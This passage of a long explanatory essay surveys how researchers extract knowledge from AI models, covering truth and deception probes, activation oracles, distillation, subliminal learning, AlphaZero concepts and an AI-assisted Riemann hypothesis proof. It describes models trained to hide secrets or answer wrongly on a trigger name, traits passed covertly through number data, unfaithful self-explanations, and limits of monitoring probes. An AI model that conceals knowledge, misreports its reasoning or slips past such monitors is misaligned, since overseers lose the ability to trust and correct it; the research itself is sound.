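But other properties besides truth also reverse between "Yes" and "No", such as whether a typical person would agree, or whether a character in the text would. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any such property could achieve a perfect score on this loss. When they added the opinion of an invented person, Alice, to the questions, the method often found her opinion instead of the right answer. Burns has argued that a model probably represents only a few properties that behave like truth, so people could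 find them all and then tell them apart. That might work, but telling them apart would need evidence from outside the loss, and the candidates would include the reporter that imitates human belief.

Most later probes are again trained on labelled examples, and they work well on material similar to their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a probe to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses from Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests, though they did not think it reliable enough to use as a defence. Hadas Orgad and colleagues had found in 2024 that probes for errors did not carry over well from one dataset to another. Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe may succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty, and knowing that one answer is wrong does not reveal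 the right one. Truth probes are therefore useful on questions like those they were trained on, but it is doubtful that they work on the questions for which people most want them.

### Translating activations into sentences

An ordinary probe also answers only the question its makers chose. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The prompt to the oracle contains a few placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "What is this person's favourite food?" At each placeholder, the program adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

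h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about hidden instructions given to a chatbot, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the place where the activations were taken.

The tests used secrets that researchers had planted in the models. One group of models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states. For one of the three kinds of secret, though, researchers could do better without reading activations, by having the model continue a message in the user's voice that began with words like "The secret is".

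An oracle may answer correctly only because it has reconstructed the surrounding text from traces in the activations. One of its three training tasks rewards this. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 imaginary people and gave the oracle activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. The oracle answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time for the open models, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy, and 35 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The facts were not in the sentence, so the oracle must have got some of them from what the weights had added to the activations. But the open models answered more than 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly. Oracles are therefore a poor substitute for asking the model, and make most sense where it has been trained to withhold the answer.

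They also answer when they lack the information to do so, because nobody trained them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds faults in the conversations and the prediction task used for training, and still lists text reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Its proposed changes include reading several layers at once and training on text the model itself wrote.

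*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that no longer needs questions and answers for training. One language model describes an activation in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activation from only that description. Reinforcement learning trains the two models together, rewarding accurate rebuilding. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of the features. By the researchers' own measures, the descriptions became more informative during training.

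If the second model can accurately rebuild the activation from the description, the description carries information about the activation. Some of its sentences may still be false, because the reward doesn't require the second model to use the words as a human reader would. Training could leave in a false detail that helps with the rebuilding or doesn't make it worse. Readers may also trust the description more than they should, because a fluent paragraph is more persuasive than a probe's score of 0.7.

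### The part that a model can put into words

Oracles and autoencoders leave open how much of a model's internal activity has anything to do with words. Researchers at Anthropic studied this in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in Claude's activations that make the model more likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activation h would alter the last layer's activations at that token and the later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

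J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then applied J to an activation and used the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would tend to make the model say. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to say "spider" from how the model uses that idea in one particular prompt.

When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers contained "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new word 70 per cent of the time after such a swap. This is better evidence than an oracle's description because changing the supposed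 thought also changed the answer.

These word-linked directions make up a small part of the activations. About 25 were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a word-linked part, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They then tested the effect of swapping each part for another concept's when the model had to name a concept it was representing internally. Swapping the word-linked part put the new concept among the model's five most likely outputs 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

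The model can use information that lies outside this part, but it can't report it from there. In one test, the researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word-linked directions. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width while no number appeared in its word list. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the list and the model answered correctly. It had already been using this information, and the question brought it into a form that the model could report.

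This method may not bring out everything a model has learned. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but the circuit described earlier combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits. Its explanation was closer to its training text than to its actual computation. The same problem is likely to arise when people try to learn a new method from a model by asking how it did something.

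Much of the other nine-tenths seems to be routine matter such as syntax rather than hidden knowledge. The method can name only ideas that correspond to a single token. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so a reader who sees "dog", "man" and "bite" cannot tell who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues think the lists are useful but not sufficient for monitoring a model, partly because the model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using the word-linked directions.

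### Checking an answer that nobody knows

Suppose a model, a probe and an oracle all indicate that an untested compound will lower blood pressure. Their agreement is some evidence that the model's weights hold this prediction, but not that the prediction is true. GPTKB, for example, gives Vannevar Bush the wrong number of children. If that error is in GPT-4o mini's weights, every accurate extraction method will return it.

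Researchers can test an extraction method on cases where they know the answer but have given the method no help with it, such as secrets planted in a model or questions harder than those used in training. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on easier questions recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the models lost on harder ones. This is encouraging, but people knew the answers to the harder questions too. Trusting a probe on questions nobody can answer requires assuming that it still detects the same thing, which the diamond example gives reason to doubt.

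Finding out whether the compound works requires a trial outside the model. A proof checker can test mathematical claims. An isolated fact may have no such test. If no record of someone's birthday survives, the best anyone can do is measure how often the model is right about similar people whose birthdays are on record, and treat its answer as a guess with those odds. A rule is easier to check because it predicts future cases, so people can write down the predictions and count how many come true.

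## Training a second model on the first

Questioning a model can extract statements from it, but not an ability such as solving equations. To copy an ability, developers use knowledge distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move to a network of a different size. If the knowledge is the mapping from inputs to outputs, a network with different weights can hold it too.

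### What the wrong answers reveal

An image classifier normally trains on labels, which give only the right answer. A trained teacher gives some probability to every answer. It might give a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. It might rate one handwritten 2 as a thousand times more likely to be a 3 than a 7, with the reverse for another 2. Both images have the label "2", but the small probabilities show which other digits each one resembles, and so how the teacher generalises.

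These probabilities are too small to affect the student's loss much, so Hinton and colleagues made the distribution flatter. A network first gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, the same setting that controls randomness when a language model writes. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at temperature 4. The higher temperature keeps the order the same but gives the third answer more weight in the loss. The student learns to match these "soft targets" at the high temperature, then runs at temperature 1 after training. Very small students did best at moderate temperatures, which suggests that they lacked the capacity to learn from the least likely answers.

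On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained on labels made 146. When the smaller network was trained with the large network's soft targets, it made 74. Some of the gain may have come from the soft targets' general tendency to prevent overfitting, since the network that made 146 errors had no protection against it. But the large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and Hinton and colleagues believe the soft targets passed on what it had learned from them, even though the smaller network never saw a shifted image.

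The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, but only 14 after they raised its score for "3" by a fixed amount. They chose that amount using the test, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Still, the student had learned to recognise a digit it had never seen, from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

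### Imitating a chatbot's text

When the teacher is a language model, the student can learn at every token of a text from soft targets (the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token). Outsiders usually see only the text a commercial model writes, but they can still train a student on it in the ordinary way, treating each token as the right answer.

An early study of this approach, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), had discouraging results. It tested models with up to 13 billion parameters that were trained on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations posted online. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on factual questions about Wikipedia topics, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 per cent after the training, while ChatGPT scored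 31.

The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did so 81 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training. The student's answers also sounded more authoritative, which may be why the raters missed the errors.

Narrower imitation worked better. Training the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to those in the factual test raised its score from 20 to 27 per cent. So few examples are unlikely to have contained most of the answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to use what it has already learned, so the strength of the starting model matters more than the number of imitation examples.

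### Imitating worked reasoning

A teacher's text can also include its working. The Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its reasoning model R1 and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports their scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
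| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning instead, 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% |

R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a student model can't score well by sounding confident. The problems had been public for about a year, and some may have been in the models' training data. That could have raised all the scores, but it doesn't readily explain why the 32-billion-parameter student did so much better than a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning.

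For mathematical reasoning, DeepSeek's results overturn the broad pessimism of 2023. They are compatible with two of the earlier findings, that focused imitation works better than general imitation and that a good starting model matters. They do not show that imitation can transfer all the facts a teacher knows. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the contest but much lower than it on the GPQA science questions, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. One would expect this pattern if a small model can learn a procedure but has little room for facts, although GPQA tests reasoning as well as knowledge.

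The student models may have had some of this ability before DeepSeek trained them. But Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, which suggests that it does more than bring out existing abilities.

### Correcting the student's own text

A student model trained on its teacher's finished answers learns to continue text that the teacher generated, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher evaluates each token.

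In the simplest version, the penalty for each token is

log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

If the student wrote a token to which it gave a probability of 0.6, the penalty is about 4.1 when the teacher gave that token 0.01, and about 0.2 when the teacher gave it 0.5. Reinforcement learning may give a long solution only one score at the end, whereas this method can show where the solution went wrong. It is the most common version of on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

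The average penalty over the student's possible tokens is called the reverse KL divergence. It is high when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains that minimising it pushes the student towards one good way of answering, rather than the teacher's full range. A student can therefore become good at a task while losing some of the teacher's other ways of answering. The overview adds that training can become unstable if the student is much weaker than the teacher.

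Developers now also use distillation to combine models. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites reports from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and others of training several specialist models and distilling them into one. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists. The student wrote answers in batches of 512, and the specialist in the relevant field evaluated each answer. During this stage the student received none of the usual rewards for correct answers, so it learned only from the specialists' probabilities.

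Learning from new teachers can make a student model forget what it knew before. NVIDIA therefore trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with an earlier version of itself as the teacher in fields that had no specialist. The teacher can also be the same model with more information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of a model is given a problem and its solution, and it evaluates the work of a copy that is given only the problem.

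On-policy distillation doesn't always produce a full copy. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), smaller models distilled from a 12-billion-parameter translation model came close to same-sized models that had gone through the full training separately, but did not consistently match them.

### Distilling into readable statements

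Distillation can also produce text that people can read. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) introduced ATOMIC-10X, a collection of common-sense statements generated by GPT-3. As *CAR* (2023) explains, the researchers prompted GPT-3 with everyday events and relations from ATOMIC, an earlier collection written by people. For example, the event "someone misses the last bus" and the relation "as a result, that person wants" might produce "to call a taxi". A separate model, the critic, scored the statements so that the researchers could discard the weak ones. They also trained a student model on the collection. GPTKB gathered facts by repeatedly questioning a model, whereas these researchers sought knowledge that people seldom write down.

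*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* argues that such knowledge does not appear in simple form in ordinary text, so a program could not easily collect it by searching documents. GPT-3 may have inferred it from many stories in which people miss buses, though its training data may also have included similar statements.

*CAR* trained models on the statements and tested them on five sets of common-sense questions. Models trained only on the larger collection, ATOMIC-10X, did no better than those trained on the human-written ATOMIC. *CAR* attributes this to the greater quality and diversity of the human statements. People can at least inspect the generated statements and remove the bad ones, which they cannot do with knowledge in a student model's weights.

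### Students that differ from their teachers

A student can perform well without computing the same thing as its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often students and teachers gave the same answer. With a small network and images of digits, they agreed more than 99 per cent of the time. With larger networks, more varied photographs and five networks together as the teacher, the best method reached only 86 per cent. Students trained on a different teacher often agreed with the original one nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from both models being right.

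Too little capacity can't be the main reason a student fails to match its teacher. In one experiment, the two had the same design, so the teacher's weights would have given the student a perfect match. After 300 passes through the training data, they agreed on about 79 per cent of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on 83 per cent. Training was failing to find a solution that existed. Starting the student from a mixture of 37.5 per cent the teacher's trained weights and 62.5 per cent random weights raised agreement to nearly 100 per cent. Starting it from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference.

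Stanton and colleagues found similar mismatches in a small text-classification experiment. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models and found only a weak relationship between how closely a student's reasoning resembled its teacher's and how well the student performed. It measured the similarity of the written reasoning, so it can't show whether the models' internal computations matched.

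### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire a trait that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and then fine-tuned a student on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the preference for cats, although the numbers contained no reference to cats.

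Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They removed any output containing anything other than three-digit numbers and punctuation, and kept 10,000 examples. The teacher and student started from the same weights, but only the teacher received the instruction about its favourite animal. One proposed explanation is that some numbers and words share weights, so an update that makes the student more likely to write the teacher's numbers can also make it more likely to write "cat". There is no obvious reason why a student with unrelated weights would link the same numbers with cats.

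Like Cloud's team with its open-weight models, Nief and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table W of weights, the correction is the product of two narrow tables:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, and r, the rank, limits how complex it can be. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 64,000 adjustable numbers.

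The effect depended heavily on the LoRA rank. When the teacher favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1 per cent of its answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512, compared with 9 per cent before fine-tuning. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, and usually disappeared when the opening instructions in the test differed from those used in training. At rank 32, removing the standard instruction that begins "You are Qwen" reduced the figure from 50 to 13 per cent.

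This makes subliminal learning look fragile, but the experiments can't establish all that the title claims. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The numbers in the training data contain no statement about cats, so retrieving them cannot explain the new preference for cats. Developers therefore can't rule out an unwanted trait just by reading the data they use for distillation.

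### A copy without an explanation

DeepSeek could copy much of R1's skill at contest mathematics without anyone understanding how R1 chooses its next step. The 800,000 samples are readable, but they contain only what R1 wrote, not the computation that produced it. A model's written method can differ from the one it uses, as in the earlier example of Claude adding 36 and 59.

A smaller student may be easier to study. DeepSeek's smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, while its teacher, R1, has 671 billion. Stanton and colleagues cite work on distilling large networks into simpler models that people can interpret, for example to help explain medical diagnoses. Such a student might reveal a pattern that the teacher had learned but no person had noticed.

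The student might also have learned a pattern that the teacher doesn't use. Researchers who want to learn about the teacher therefore need to compare the two models on unfamiliar inputs, especially those where the teacher makes unusual mistakes. If a student trained on a different teacher matches the first teacher just as well on those inputs, the first student's workings may explain the task but reveal little about its particular teacher.

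## Turning what models learn into human understanding

Distillation can pass an ability from one model to another while people learn nothing. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, has suggested making human understanding the main product instead. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes this idea under the name "microscope AI". Developers would train a model to predict a body of data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and then use that knowledge themselves, without having the model act in the world.

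The post gives the example of Google Translate, whose users want translations. A linguist could use a microscope to study what the system learned about languages in order to translate. Asking a model to explain itself is no substitute, because its explanation may not match what it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1, but it had computed the sum a different way.

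The proposal assumes that people can understand a large network with enough work. Olah imagines turning one into readable computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but faithful to the original network. He had noticed that better image classifiers tended to have clearer internal concepts. He expected this to continue until models reached roughly human ability, after which their concepts would stay sharp but become increasingly alien. Later work on language models is less encouraging. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same activations find partly different features.

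Another objection is that a company that has to study its model before using what the model knows will probably lose to a competitor that lets its model act. Olah largely accepts this, and puts more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before release. The objection matters less in science, where people often want the explanation for its own sake. But they would still have to test what they found against real-world evidence, as with any other answer extracted from a model.

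### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The fullest test of this idea so far comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; journal version 2025). AlphaZero is not a language model. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its skill can't be a blend of human examples. It has a neural network that judges positions and suggests moves, and a search program that explores how the game might continue.

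A chess program can beat people just by calculating more, but Schut and colleagues were interested in knowledge that people lack, or new ways of using what they already know. Chess writers had spotted patterns in AlphaZero's games, such as advancing the pawns near the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues argue that this approach is biased towards ideas people already know how to recognise, so they searched AlphaZero's activations instead.

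They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer, and find it by solving

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to conditions that express the concept

Here d is the number of activations in the layer. Keeping the sum of absolute values small pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes whatever the concept doesn't need. For a concept behind a plan, the conditions require v to score the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred higher than an inferior line. The method can therefore find ideas that take several moves to carry out. It will miss any concept that the network doesn't represent as a single direction.

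Next, the researchers filtered the concepts for novelty. They compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by human games, and kept concepts containing information found only in the first set. The human games covered a wider range of positions, so greater variety in AlphaZero's games can't explain the difference. But the filter is based on games people have played, and a grandmaster may know an idea without ever using it in one.

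They also checked that each concept could be taught. They showed examples of it to another AI agent that didn't know it, and kept the concept only if the examples helped the agent with a related task. This guards against directions that meet the mathematical criteria but aren't useful to anyone else.

Finally, the researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They relied on the players to work out the pattern from examples and did not try to put such ideas into words.

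All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing examples of its play, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions and stop considering the rest, whereas AlphaZero never acquired those habits. If so, much of what the grandmasters learned was how to combine familiar ideas in ways that centuries of human play had not produced.

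The study had only four players, and because it compared the same players before and after, their improvement could have another explanation. A grandmaster who noticed only that the answer tended to be a quiet, surprising move would also improve, without learning any particular concept. Agreeing with AlphaZero on selected puzzles is also not the same as winning more games. The study is still good evidence that experts can learn something from a network's internal states, though it is less clear what they learned.

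The same procedure would be much harder with a language model. In chess, a strong program can check whether a suggested move is good, but there is often no such check on a claim about history or medicine. Novelty would also be harder to establish. AlphaZero learned from its own games, which the researchers could compare with human ones, while a language model learned mostly from human writing. An idea that seems new may be in an obscure article, and even a full search of the corpus could miss a paraphrase. Researchers would also have to choose a subject, since a language model's activations mix chess with grammar, geography and everything else in its training data.

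### Getting out a formula or a program

The grandmasters could use what they had learned, but nobody wrote it down as a rule. In physics, researchers have sometimes recovered an explicit equation. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) introduced a way to do this with a graph network, which treats each object as a point, computes a "message" for each pair of connected objects, and adds up the messages that reach each object. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because bodies exert forces on each other in pairs and the forces on each body add up. After training the network, researchers use symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduces the messages.

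*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. The network had to infer the masses of the bodies as well as the forces between them. Symbolic regression on its message function then recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

Vafa and colleagues, as described earlier, got nonsense when they applied a similar formula search to a model that had learned orbits by next-token prediction. The most obvious reason for the different results is the design of the networks. A graph network has a specific component for the force between two bodies, so the researchers could search for a formula in that component alone, which made the problem small enough for their software. But by choosing this design, they had already supplied much of Newton's theory, namely that forces act between pairs of bodies and add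 up. A language model has no component set aside for gravity, so we can infer little from the success with the solar system about whether anyone could find such a law in a language model.

Recovering a known law also shows only that the method can work, since the researchers could recognise the right answer. But the approach has produced at least one new formula. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how researchers used it on a detailed simulation of dark matter and found an equation that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. Anyone can now use that equation without the network, but it describes the simulation, and astronomers would have to check whether it also holds for the real universe.

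Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction of whole programs. Their method, MIPS, works on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running internal state. Suppose such a network reads binary digits and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its internal state is a list of decimals, but after training these lists might fall into two tight clusters, one for "even" and one for "odd". MIPS would replace the clusters with the whole numbers 0 and 1, then record how each digit changes the state:

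| Current state | Next digit | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

It then searches for a formula that fits the table, such as "add the state and the digit, and take the remainder after dividing by 2", and writes the formula as Python code. A person can read that code, and it will work on sequences far longer than any in the training data.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks of this general kind, including 13 that GPT-4, which solved 30, did not. GPT-4 could draw on all the code it had read, whereas MIPS used only networks trained on the tasks themselves, so it can't have been returning a program that someone had posted online. Its successes are about the clearest evidence available that a network has learned a rule. But it failed on nearly half the tasks, even though they were simple and the networks were tiny compared with any chatbot. A large model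 represents many things at once, and its activations are unlikely to fall into a few neat clusters.

There are fewer ways to check a finding in biology than in physics or programming. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente claimed to have found a biomarker (a measurable sign) of Alzheimer's disease by interpreting a biological model. If a biomarker separates patients from healthy people in one collection of samples, the cause may be the disease, the patients' ages or the way a clinic stored its samples. Researchers would need to fix the measurement in advance and show that it works on patients from other clinics, preferably before doctors have diagnosed them. Without such evidence from independent groups, the biomarker is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

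### A proof without an explanation

In mathematics, researchers now have an extreme case of the opposite problem, where they are nearly certain of a result but understand very little of it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is about 17 million lines of Lean code, or some 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page. Proof checkers have accepted it, but Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, 2026).

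Kevin Buzzard remarked that mathematicians know the proof is correct without knowing what it is, and this is true of Alpöge as well. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), writes that a proof used to require an author who understood it, but now the proof and the understanding are "two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford had called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it away instead. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof, which other people can now try to read.

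Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful even without an explanation. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume it. Those results no longer need that assumption. Pintz (2026), in *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, already builds on the Lindelöf hypothesis, which follows from Riemann's, to derive a result about where a large class of functions similar to the zeta function can equal zero. His result relies on the announced theorem being true but uses nothing from Claude's method.

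But almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians cared less about confirming it than about understanding it. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard told The New York Times. They had hoped a proof would give them ideas they could use on other problems.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. In their view, proofs have a special status because a reader can, in principle, go through the argument and see that it holds without relying on anyone's word. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code, so anyone who accepts the result is trusting the software and the people who ran it.

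A reader of Calegari's blog offers a counterexample. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof took many people decades and nobody understands all of it. De Toffoli and Duede partly allow for this, since they grant that mathematicians routinely trust one another outside their own specialities. A proof whose parts various people understand also differs from one with parts that nobody understood when it came out. De Toffoli and Duede's argument seems right about what is missing, but "empty" is too strong when others can already use the theorem and the explanation may still come.

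### Making the proof readable

People began shortening the proof within days. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called it a joke. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same results as the original. Because Lean can check every revision, they could cut code without breaking the proof unnoticed.

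The proof is still code even after being shortened, so others have been turning it into ordinary mathematics. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, with help from three AI systems, wrote a 265-page account that leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes Rubinstein's 15-step outline of the argument and two longer expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems wrote much of both expositions, and nobody has fully reviewed them yet. The mathematician Abhishek Saha expects a joint effort could produce a readable proof of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

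Rubinstein's outline gives some idea of why the proof works. One central step is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements can conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. The proof uses a far more elaborate version of this conflict to get the estimates about prime numbers that it needs.

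Olga Holtz of Berkeley tried to explain one part of the argument completely in a six-page note of 2 December, which she wrote with help from ChatGPT (MeteoWeb, *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani*, 2026). She defines a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The value at j⁴ gets a weight of 4j³, which is roughly the gap to the next fourth power. For j = 100, the weight is 4,000,000 and the gap is 4,060,401. The weighted values therefore approximate an average over all numbers.

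Holtz proves that if this average stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero in the wrong place would push the average above it. Her argument uses only mathematics published before Alpöge's announcement, so a specialist can follow it without reading any Lean. But she doesn't prove that the average stays below the limit, which is the hardest part of the proof and depends on the long chain of transformations that Claude is said to have suggested. Readers of the note can see why the limit matters, but they still have to trust the software that it holds.

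### When people reuse an idea

The unit-distance proof of May 2026 had a very different reception. Trefor Bazett reports in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* that people who had read the proof adapted its central technique a week later to resolve another well-known problem, the sum-product conjecture. This concerns how many different results you get when you add or multiply the members of a set of numbers in pairs. The set {1, 2, 3, 4}, for instance, gives seven different sums and nine different products. The conjecture is that for large sets at least one of the two counts must be close to the square of the number of members.

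Adapting a technique to a new problem is much better evidence of understanding than agreeing that every step is valid, because people have to know what makes the technique work and which details they can change. The unit-distance proof was easier to reuse because it came with a companion paper in which mathematicians explained it, whereas Alpöge released only code and a short note. The Riemann proof is also far longer and much more recent, so the fact that nobody had reused it in a similar way by early December doesn't show that nobody will.

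An earlier result on the same function may be a better guide. In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman showed that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann predicted, a result Anthropic credits to Claude. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slightly stronger bound, 67.35 per cent, by Knausgård from October. So specialists took up the result quickly, although someone can find a new proof by avoiding the original idea rather than understanding it.

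Reuse of a method is weaker evidence that people understand it when an AI system does the reusing. Root.cz reports that on 29 November Axiom Math announced it had extended the method of the Riemann proof to functions for number systems larger than the whole numbers. The extension assumes three outside theorems, and people still had to confirm that the code states them correctly. If the extension holds up, the method is general enough to use elsewhere, but a program could have extended it without anyone learning why it works.

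### Testing whether people have learned anything

The most direct test is whether people do better on new cases without the model. For AlphaZero's concepts, researchers could randomly split a larger group of strong players in two. One half would study examples of a concept, and the other half would study an equal number of good AlphaZero moves that are unrelated to one another. Both would then face new positions without a computer. Some positions should seem to fit the concept even though its usual move would be a mistake, because players who had learned only to look for surprising retreats would get those wrong.

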